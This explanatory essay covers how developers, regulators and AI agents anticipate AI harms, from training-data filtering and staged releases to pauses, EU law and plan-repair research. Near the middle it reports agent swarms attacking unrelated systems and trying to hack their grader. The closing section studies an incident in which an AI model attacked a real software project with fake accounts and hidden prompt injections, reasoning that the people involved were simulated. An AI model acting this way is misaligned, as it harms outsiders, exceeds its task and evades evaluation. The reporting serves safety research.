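Before OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to the public in 2022, it expected some people to ask for gore and pornography. A company can block such requests once a model is finished, but users look for ways around the block, so OpenAI also changed the training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how its staff trained software to recognize graphic violence and sexual content, then removed the matching pictures. They preferred to remove too much because it is much easier to train a model on more images later than to remove something it has already learned.

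The filter had the side effect of removing more pictures of women than of men, probably because more of the sexual images showed women. The word "woman" became 14 percent rarer in the data and "man" only 6 percent rarer, so the model was more likely to draw men. OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It could do so because it had compared the filtered data with the original. A team that considered the problem solved might have skipped that comparison.

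Only OpenAI could make this change, and it affected only OpenAI's product. In August 2022 a rival, Stability AI, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, and users could remove the safety filter by editing a little code. That November, Stability AI filtered the training data more strictly for version 2.0. Users complained, and within weeks the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. It said the strict filter had also removed harmless pictures. That is a real defect, but the episode shows that customers can quickly get a safeguard weakened.

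Katzman and colleagues expect this kind of pressure. Thorough anticipation takes time, labor and money, and even a well-meaning company may struggle to pay for it when its competitors skip it. They suggest that governments reward companies for reducing harm, or make them more liable when they fail to look for it.

### Holding back a release

A developer that can't make a model safe enough can limit who gets it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs, but at first withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ending with the full 1.5 billion in November.

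OpenAI and outside researchers studied the smaller versions in the meantime. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, rating them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The version below that scored 6.07. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's writing about 95 percent of the time. When it published the full model, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the earlier versions.

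The delay did OpenAI little harm, since it wasn't selling GPT-2, but other researchers had to wait and some accused the company of seeking publicity. The delay couldn't have lasted much longer anyway, because in August 2019 two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

GPT-2 looks harmless now. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it "quaint" and cites the alarm over it as a reason to doubt Anthropic, several of whose founders were then at OpenAI. That criticism of the forecast is fair, but OpenAI didn't know in February how people would use the model, and releasing it in stages was a fairly easy way to find out. Staged release would have worked less well if the fears had been justified, because OpenAI could postpone the next version but couldn't take back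 one that people had downloaded.

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Mythos models, so it can withdraw access as well as delay it. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

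Approving users helps because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. A hospital's security team needs to know how someone could break into its network, and so does a criminal. A filter based only on the question must allow both or block both, but when users have to apply for access, the company at least learns who is asking.

The arrangement still depends heavily on the filters, because anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards is using the same model as the approved users of Mythos. In late November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He added, in the passage quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), that Anthropic had limited its employees'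 use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

Restricting access reduces the developer's sales and harms the defenders who are left out. A large bank has staff who can fill in an application, but a rural clinic with one part-time technician may never hear that it can apply. If only large organizations get the best defensive tools, early action will have strengthened those that were already strongest. The developer could reserve places for small hospitals and volunteer software projects, or let an outside body choose who gets access.

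It is too early to say how many attacks the restriction has prevented. At best, it gives defenders a head start. Amodei estimates in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Approved defenders probably have no longer than that to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

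### Slowing the pace

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. First, progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

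Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because they also need enough time at each stage.

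In *Cyber attacks?*, Blanchette and Vaast (2026) want organizations to use the time to build anticipatory thinking into testing and governance, so that they look for unlikely but damaging failures before these occur instead of patching each loophole after an agent has used it. If a company's agents broke out of one test, for instance, it could just close that exit, or it could also ask which other systems the agents could reach and what they would gain by attacking them. Asking those questions takes longer, and a company hurrying to its next release will be tempted to skip them. The proposal complements Amodei's, since a slower schedule does little good if the company spends the time doing the same tests.

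By the end of November, Anthropic had started to slow some of its own work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and described the company's voluntary measures. To improve its next model's alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step toward a speed limit.

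For the law, Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put these measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results as medians of wide distributions.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
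| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout takeoff, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | In force from January 2027 and applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run causes an overall delay of two or three days because its research continued. Staff can keep testing ideas on a smaller scale, and a run that starts in January can use what they learned in December. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the overall delay.

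The 14-day wait slows research. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 25 percent faster than the last. During the wait they use the old model, and spend 14 days on work that would take 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. Over five generations, that adds up to 14 days. If each new model doubled their speed instead, they would lose 7 days per wait, or 35 days over five generations. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a short, repeated wait can matter more than a longer delay to a single run, and why it matters more as AI does more of the research.

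Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", which is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Six weeks is about half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. The delay could still reduce risk, because if improving security takes six weeks, Anthropic would otherwise have trained a more valuable model behind its old defenses. But none of the measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted, and Lifland estimates that even the proposed law would gain less than half a year.

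Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Slowing down within the United States might be sufficient if alignment needs only a year or so of extra work, but if it needs ten years, Amodei's measures would serve as preparation for a much larger effort.

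They also disagree about what the government should limit. According to CyberScoop, Amodei would rather it block the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland's group would rather it cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. A cap also slows harmless work, but an inspector could probably check it more easily than an argument about safety.

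### Who gains from a slower race

Anthropic was leading the race when it proposed slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the proposal may be sincere but is also strategically useful, because it would give leading companies time to deal with problems that rapid improvement has caused them. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* argues that a company earning billions would keep its revenue while its competitors stopped advancing.

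This criticism applies better to industry-wide rules than to Anthropic's own delay. A company that waits alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. A rule that stopped everyone would keep the current leaders ahead, while a waiting period for only the most capable models would mostly hold those leaders back. The details of a law therefore matter more than the motives of the person who suggested it, though those who would benefit from the law shouldn't write them.

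The delay didn't obviously cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News, although share prices can move for many reasons. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but evaluators inside the company could, and Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access".

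Moving staff is a clearer sacrifice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was also moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his own account, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. This effect seems most plausible for practices that rivals can copy easily. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint tends to give way to commercial pressure unless someone verifies and enforces it. They note that Anthropic's own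 scaling policy now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals.

### Laws about foreseeable harm

A law can require every developer to look for harms, including those from misuse. The EU's AI Act does this by covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

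Suppose a company sells software that summarizes and scores job applications, and intends recruiters to read the applications too. A busy recruiter might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The company should expect this, but it would be more excusable not to foresee criminals using the scores to work out how to get an accomplice hired at a bank.

The Act classifies hiring as a high-risk use. The developer of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of its intended use and its foreseeable misuse. The developer must then remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give users the information they need. In this example, the developer could hide the score until the recruiter has opened the application.

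Before using the system, an organization sometimes has to make a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what could harm them, who will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This duty covers public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, banks that score people's credit, and insurers that price life and health policies. It doesn't cover an ordinary private employer, which could therefore use the hiring software without making this assessment, though the developer would still have to make its own.

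Most of these duties don't apply yet. The definition of foreseeable misuse has applied since February 2025, and the Act originally set August 2026 for the high-risk duties. In 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of whether the assessments prevent harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics facing AI to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The Act is similarly slow, since lawmakers passed it in 2024 and its main duties begin at the end of 2027.

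Assessments also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. One that costs €200,000 takes 0.02 percent of annual revenue at a firm that earns €1 billion, and 20 percent at a firm that earns €1 million. The Act lets small companies file simpler documentation, which should help. Governments could also publish worked examples or pay for shared testing, so that small firms don't each have to rediscover the same risks.

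The definition is circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse as the result of foreseeable behavior. Someone still has to decide what a company should have foreseen, usually after the harm has happened and looks obvious. Katzman and colleagues propose judging the developer's process instead. Companies would describe how they looked for possible effects and what they did in response. If a product then hurt someone, officials would check whether the team had gone through each stage of planning, foresight, action and evaluation, and whether it had followed best practice. If it hadn't, the company would be liable for failing to address reasonably foreseeable harms.

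If the hiring software also scored video interviews and gave low marks to people with facial paralysis, the company could argue under the usual approach that nobody in the business had thought of this. Under the proposal, officials would ask whether the company had consulted disabled applicants, and if it hadn't, "we didn't think of it" would count against it. Companies would lose much of the advantage of not looking for such problems, and careful ones would be protected from the charge that they should have predicted everything.

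The weakness is that a team can follow every step badly. It could hold a workshop, file the notes and still release a product with an obvious fault, and it might escape blame if only its process were judged. A better rule would probably treat a poor process as evidence of fault without treating a good one as a complete defense. Katzman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled the standards for judging a process, and that companies may use compliance as "ethics-washing". They point out that even a superficial assessment leaves records that an auditor can examine later. They also want unions and community groups to have the power to contest a company's claims, and employees who report risks to have legal protection.

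A written list of harms can also become evidence against the company that wrote it, so lawyers may advise engineers to keep the list short. Katzman's proposal weakens that incentive because a suspiciously short list would suggest a poor process, but it will work only if reviewers know what an adequate list looks like.

Amodei proposes legislation that would require assessments even earlier, whenever a company began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Agents can do damage before anyone sells them, as the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident suggests. Lifland supports the idea but expects disputes over the government's decisions, because the science of assessing such risks is still poor.

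### What a state must be able to do

Some harms will get past all these measures, so governments also need to prepare for them. The usual method is to rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI, where experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. In August 2026 they proposed capability-based planning, a method from defense and homeland security that starts from the capabilities a state would need across many possible futures.

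A government can ask what would happen if a model copied itself today from its developer's computers onto rented machines in the cloud, even without knowing how likely that is. It can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether any law would let officials order the cloud company to switch the machines off.

Mengesha and colleagues built a library of 28 such scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each class, they chose three features with two possible values each, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then looked for scenarios to fit the eight combinations, which makes it harder to fill the library with variations on one familiar danger. An American preparedness list from the 2000s was skewed towards terrorism because twelve of the fifteen scenarios behind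 it involved terrorism.

The next step is to list capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. There are 65. Raters consider each capability in each scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario call for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much its use would cost others.

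A government can use the resulting table to choose capabilities that suit its priorities. If it wants capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, the best choices are mobilizing its institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Those two lead under nearly every rule that Mengesha and colleagues tried. The exception is a rule that counts a capability only if it would change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualifies in only 4 percent of the 28 scenarios (about one), while containing a model's deployment qualifies in 32 percent (about nine).

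In this pilot, only one of the capabilities seemed easy to improvise. Responses to biological and cyber attacks could draw partly on existing institutions. Some loss-of-control scenarios, however, required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, and a government with 11 of them might fail about as badly as one with none.

These results are provisional because Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated none more than twice. The full table would have 1,820 cells, so using three raters per cell would require 5,460 judgments. The method also identifies what a government should have, but not when to fund it or whether a particular country already has it.

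Even so, two of the recommendations are easy enough to follow now. A government can name the institution that would lead in each kind of crisis and check whether that institution knows whom to call at the AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. Governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, when they were already short of time. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents also depend on this preparation, because a report achieves little if the office that receives it can't contain the problem. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027.

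### When a warning helps attackers

A public list of what a government can't do might help its enemies. Mengesha and colleagues think the benefits outweigh this risk, because their scenarios come from published sources, the list describes government functions rather than methods of attack, and a capable adversary could work out the gaps anyway. This reasoning is convincing for a statement like "no agency is in charge of escaped models", but less so for a specific flaw in software that people are using.

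In October 2026 security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. The researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, but word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before sites were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

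A leak before a fix is released can lengthen the time that websites are exposed to attack. Suppose websites take up to five days to install a fix, and attackers need one day to learn from the fix how to exploit the flaw. Sites are then exposed for up to four days. If a leak three days before the release lets attackers work out the flaw in two days, they can start a day before the fix is available, and sites are exposed for up to six days. On the first of those days, a website's owner can only restrict access or shut the site down.

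The outcome was better than many had feared. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks. Five days is too short to tell whether this was because defenders acted quickly or because attackers were slow.

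Software developers can sometimes warn people without describing the danger. In 2022 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced a week ahead that they would release an urgent fix on November 1, so that technicians could be ready. They withheld the details until then. AI makes even such limited warnings riskier, because an attacker who knows only that a program contains a serious flaw can now use a model to search the code for it, much as the researchers did with PHP.

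## AI agents that look for ways their own plans could fail

Developers, regulators and hospital managers can anticipate what an AI agent might do, and the agent could also search its own plans for weaknesses before acting. *The Anticipatory Paradigm*, which Adam Amos-Binks, Dustin Dannenhauer and Leilani Gilpin published in *AI Magazine* in 2023, argues that AI systems in safety-critical work need anticipatory thinking to manage unlikely but severe risks. Anticipatory thinking is the deliberate search through diverse possible futures for threats that can be reduced now. The paper also argues that researchers should change how they evaluate AI systems.

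Most AI systems come from what the paper calls the optimization paradigm, in which developers train a system to get the best possible score. That score is usually an average over many examples, and an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one road scene in 10,000 is dangerous in an unusual way. System A gets that scene wrong, along with 10 of the 9,999 ordinary ones. System B handles the unusual scene but gets 20 ordinary ones wrong. A looks better because it makes 11 errors to B's 20. But if each ordinary error is a needless slowdown that does 1 unit of harm, and the unusual one is a crash that does 1,000, A's errors do 1,010 units of harm and B's do 20.

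Developers can give a crash more weight in the score if they know about the driving scene and have examples of it. If nobody has recorded the scene, the system has to infer what could go wrong from its knowledge of roads.

### A test of anticipatory thinking in people

*Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* (Geden, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of this skill for people. Test-takers receive a topic, such as feeding 8.5 billion people in 2030, and list uncertain events, each paired with an effect. One pair might be a large war and the destruction of farmland. They can build chains of consequences by using the effect in one pair as the event in the next.

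The 210 participants, all living in the United States, came from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They had ten minutes for each of two topics, both set ten years in the future: the effect of smart-home technology on older adults, and the availability and use of leisure time. Three raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 for originality, detail and how creatively they linked the event to its effect. Only each person's best two answers counted toward these ratings, so listing obvious possibilities as well did not lower anyone's score. A fourth measure was the number of different subjects the answers covered.

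The overall score had a correlation of 0.53 with divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, and 0.39 with verbal reasoning. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) People who do well seem to be good both at producing possibilities and at reasoning about them. The reasoning result is a little less certain, because a software error removed that test's three-minute limit. Geden and colleagues had also expected mindfulness and enjoyment of difficult thinking to raise the score, and discomfort with ambiguity to lower it, but none had a clear relationship with it.

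The originality rating was supposed to capture events that are unlikely but have a large impact. It can't do this reliably, since an answer may be rare because the event is trivial. The participants were not professional analysts. The study measured only the imaginative part of anticipation and did not examine whether people with high scores prepare better.

### How an agent can repair its plan

Designers have long given agents rules for dangers they already know about. A rover might have a rule to return to its charger when its battery runs low, for example. *Anticipatory Thinking*, by Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, proposes that an agent find dangers for itself by examining a plan it has already made. The method has three steps:

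1. Find the conditions the plan depends on most. For each condition, the agent counts how many steps need it and how many times something makes it true. If many steps need a condition that becomes true only once, the plan is vulnerable.
2. Find events that would undo those conditions. The agent takes the opposite of each condition and searches its model of the world for anything that would bring that about.
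3. Add steps that reduce the damage from those events.

In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to activate beacons. The eight moves in its plan all depend on the agent being able to move, and this condition has only one source, the starting state.

The agent then looks for events that would leave it unable to move. Passing over a sandpit is one, because the agent then needs three actions to dig itself out. The wind can blow the agent five squares west after any move, and after each of the first four moves, one of those five squares has a sandpit. The agent has therefore found four gusts that could trap it.

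For the third step, the agent adds two actions to the start of its plan: buying a grappling hook and packing it. With the hook, it can leave a sandpit in one action.

Working backward from failure makes the search manageable because the agent only has to imagine the gusts that would leave it stuck, not everything the wind could do. Geden and colleagues describe a similar technique that people use, called backcasting, in which an analyst starts from a particular future and asks what would lead to it.

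### What the score leaves out

*Anticipatory Thinking* also proposes a score for the repaired plan:

score = (events prepared for / events identified) × (1 − cost of preparing / harm avoided)

The agent identified four gusts and prepared for all four. Preparing cost two actions, and the paper counts the harm avoided as three digging actions for each gust, or 12 in total. The score is

4/4 × (1 − 2/12) = 0.83.

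The score doesn't depend on whether the wind blows, just as carrying an umbrella can be right on a dry day.

But the calculation overstates the benefit. An agent with the hook still needs one action to get out of each sandpit, so it saves two actions per gust rather than three. The total saving is 8 actions, so the score should be 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A score of 0.83 would be correct for a two-move detour that avoided the sandpits.

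The formula also leaves out probabilities, so it counts all four gusts as certain to trap the agent. If each gust has a probability *p* of trapping the agent, the hook saves an average of 4 × 2 × *p* = 8*p* actions. Getting the hook takes 2 actions, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 25 percent.

| Chance that each gust traps the agent | Average actions saved | Average gain after paying for the hook | Score |
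|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |

An agent that relied on the score would buy the hook in every row. This matters less when the possible harm is very large. If each sandpit would use up 1,000 of the agent's actions and the hook prevented that entire loss, buying it would make sense at any probability above 0.05 percent, so a rough estimate of the probability would be enough to decide.

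A third problem is that the score can reward an agent for overlooking dangers. If the agent also identifies a possible earthquake that it can do nothing about, it has prepared for only four of five events, and its corrected score falls from 0.75 to 4/5 × 0.75 = 0.60, even though the plan is just as good as before. If developers trained agents to maximize this score, the agents could learn to look for fewer dangers.

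The method can also find only events that are in the agent's model of the world. If the designers had left out the wind, the agent would have found nothing wrong with its plan, just as the hotel safe's program could not account for whether the safe was empty. *Anticipatory thinking in design* (2023), from the Toyota Research Institute, identifies three challenges for any such system: representing the world, generating possible futures and evaluating them. It finds that existing techniques fall well short on all three. In the grid example, the designers had dealt with the first challenge themselves by writing down every square, sandpit and action.

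*Anticipatory Thinking* reports no experiments, leaving them until after the method is added to MIDCA, an agent design that separates reasoning about the world from monitoring that reasoning. In a report on a symposium about anticipatory thinking (AT), Amos-Binks wrote that researchers still had to answer "What is successful AT?" and find ways to measure it.

### Rare road scenes and a dungeon

*Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, 2023) proposes harder tests than the grid. It compares most current AI systems to a home insurer, which deals with a short list of known risks, such as fire and flood, and has plenty of data on each. Go is a similarly closed world. In an open world, new dangers and new ways of coping with them keep appearing.

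Two of their challenges concern self-driving cars. In the first, developers would collect objects that a car had mislabeled on real roads, such as faded stop signs, and use a generative model to produce many similar objects for testing. In the second, the car recognizes every object but misunderstands the scene. For example, a car could correctly identify traffic lights being carried by a truck and then stop for them in the middle of a freeway. The proposed test would generate scenes with ordinary objects in unusual places or positions, such as a road sign lying on the ground.

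The other two challenges use *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, a video game where the player must retrieve an orb from a dungeon with 100 levels and more than 600 kinds of monster. Death is permanent, and the game generates a new dungeon each time, so memorizing a route doesn't help. The long-term challenge is to prepare for places the player hasn't reached yet. Someone entering the spider lair needs protection against poison and may not find any inside. The effects of a bad choice often appear much later, which makes them hard for a learning system to trace back to that choice. The short-term challenge is to avoid the worst outcomes of the next few actions, perhaps by retreating to a hallway where fewer monsters can attack at once. Amos-Binks and colleagues wrote that AI had not solved the game.

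Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested foresight on the road more directly in *Thinking Ahead*. They showed AI models at least three seconds of video from a car's front camera, along with the car's path, and asked about the seconds that followed. Some questions were about what would happen, such as whether the car would change lanes. Others were "what if" questions, such as the most likely outcome if the car turned left for the next three seconds. Because the car had not made that turn, the researchers calculated the answer from the recorded positions of lanes and road users. Experts agreed with 89 percent of a sample of 150 calculated answers. However, the recorded positions don't show how other drivers might have braked or swerved if the car had turned.

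GPT-5 had the highest overall score. The table compares it with two models whose weights anyone can download.

| Question (score out of 100) | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the car change lanes? | 93.0 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| What does the nearest pedestrian intend to do? | 36.2 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Where will another road user be relative to the car? | 32.3 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
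| What would happen if the car did something else? | 20.8 | 24.4 | 10.3 |
| Overall | 48.7 | 45.5 | 45.9 |

The high scores on lane changes are probably less impressive than they look. Cars stay in their lanes most of the time, so a model that always answered "no change" would do well. A much smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL also scored exactly 97.5. On relative position, five of the models scored exactly 14.43, which suggests that they gave one answer to nearly every question. *The Anticipatory Paradigm* warns that an average over common cases can hide how little a model foresees.

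Gong and colleagues also had the models answer with the help of a world model, separate software that generated a video and a path showing what might happen next. The answers improved measurably, but how much depended on which systems the researchers combined. Training models on the same kinds of question produced substantial gains.

The models in the table are old as of late 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the recordings come from ordinary driving and contain few dangerous situations, so even a perfect score would not show that a car could cope with a truck carrying traffic lights.

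### Telling an agent what to protect

Failure is easy to recognize in the grid and on the road, where the agent gets stuck or the car hits something. But an agent doing office work can complete every task and still do harm that its plan didn't list as a failure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026), a philosophical paper, discusses the case of an agent that manages a research leader's email. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

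Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But by the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to the pattern, though not to any single decision. The agent could also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a plausible reason each time, until the confidential work had circulated widely.

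She can't prevent this by approving every action. If the agent handles 36 items an hour and she spends a minute on each, approvals take 36 minutes of every hour, and she might as well answer the email herself. Reviewing the overall pattern each month takes less time, but by then the students have gone without supervision.

Baum and colleagues propose that she set out a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The table illustrates its four parts for her case.

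| Part of the agenda | What she might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep correspondence moving and protect time for research |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Never forward unpublished work without permission |
| Considerations for unclear cases | Supervising students matters more than talking to journalists |
| Reasons to hand a decision back | Ask me before declining a second request from the same student |

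The agent's developers also have to make the agenda effective, which they can do by training the agent to follow it, restricting the agent's tools, or running the agent inside software that blocks forbidden actions. Afterward, the research leader inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. She would probably not think of the rule about second requests until she had seen the agent turn a student away twice, so the first version depends partly on later, reactive correction. Baum and colleagues accept this and present anticipatory oversight as an addition to reactive oversight, with the agenda determining when a person steps in.

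They also describe four ways the arrangement can fail. The research leader may leave something out of the agenda, the software may turn her wishes into the wrong restrictions, the agent may not follow them, or she may miss a problem when she inspects the results. The distinction is useful because different people can prevent different failures. For example, a user can write a better agenda, but only a developer can retrain the model.

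Baum and colleagues argue that a person who delegates work to an agent owes an explanation for what it did, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That seems fair if she has to explain what happened and change the agenda, but punishing her on that basis would be unfair, since most users can't check whether a model will comply.

The proposal fills a gap in the plan-repair method, which protects whatever goal the agent already has. An agent following that method would treat an angry student as a problem only if the student interfered with the schedule. But the proposal is still only philosophical, and it relies on the agent using what it knows about possible harm when deciding what to do.

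### When an agent can recognize harm and causes it anyway

An incident at the UK's AISI in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that agents will reliably look for ways their own plans could fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

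In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It submitted the code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Like the grappling hook, the fake accounts protected a plan against a possible failure. The plan depended on the maintainer accepting the code, and the accounts made a refusal less likely. An agent that became better at protecting its plans would be more dangerous in this situation.

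During the incident, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had only misunderstood, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident. In a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

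After about four additions, Mythos 5 described attacking as harmful and out of bounds more than half the time, but its behavior did not change. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed.

Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, though Järviniemi and colleagues think its better behavior may come partly from recognizing that someone might be testing its alignment. The result also depends somewhat on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

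One explanation is that the models often didn't consider the harm while working. Depending on the model, they explicitly reasoned about real-world harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked. Giving an agent a longer list of possible harms would not help if it never consults the list.

Another explanation is that the models' reasoning was biased toward the conclusion that let them continue the task. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the claim that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Anthropic also identified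 "biased reasoning" in its investigation of related incidents, along with "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

A weakness of the replays is that the maintainer in them really was simulated, so a model that recognized this might attack because it correctly believed that nobody would get hurt. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason. But the original attack was on a real person, whom Mythos 5 had also described as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

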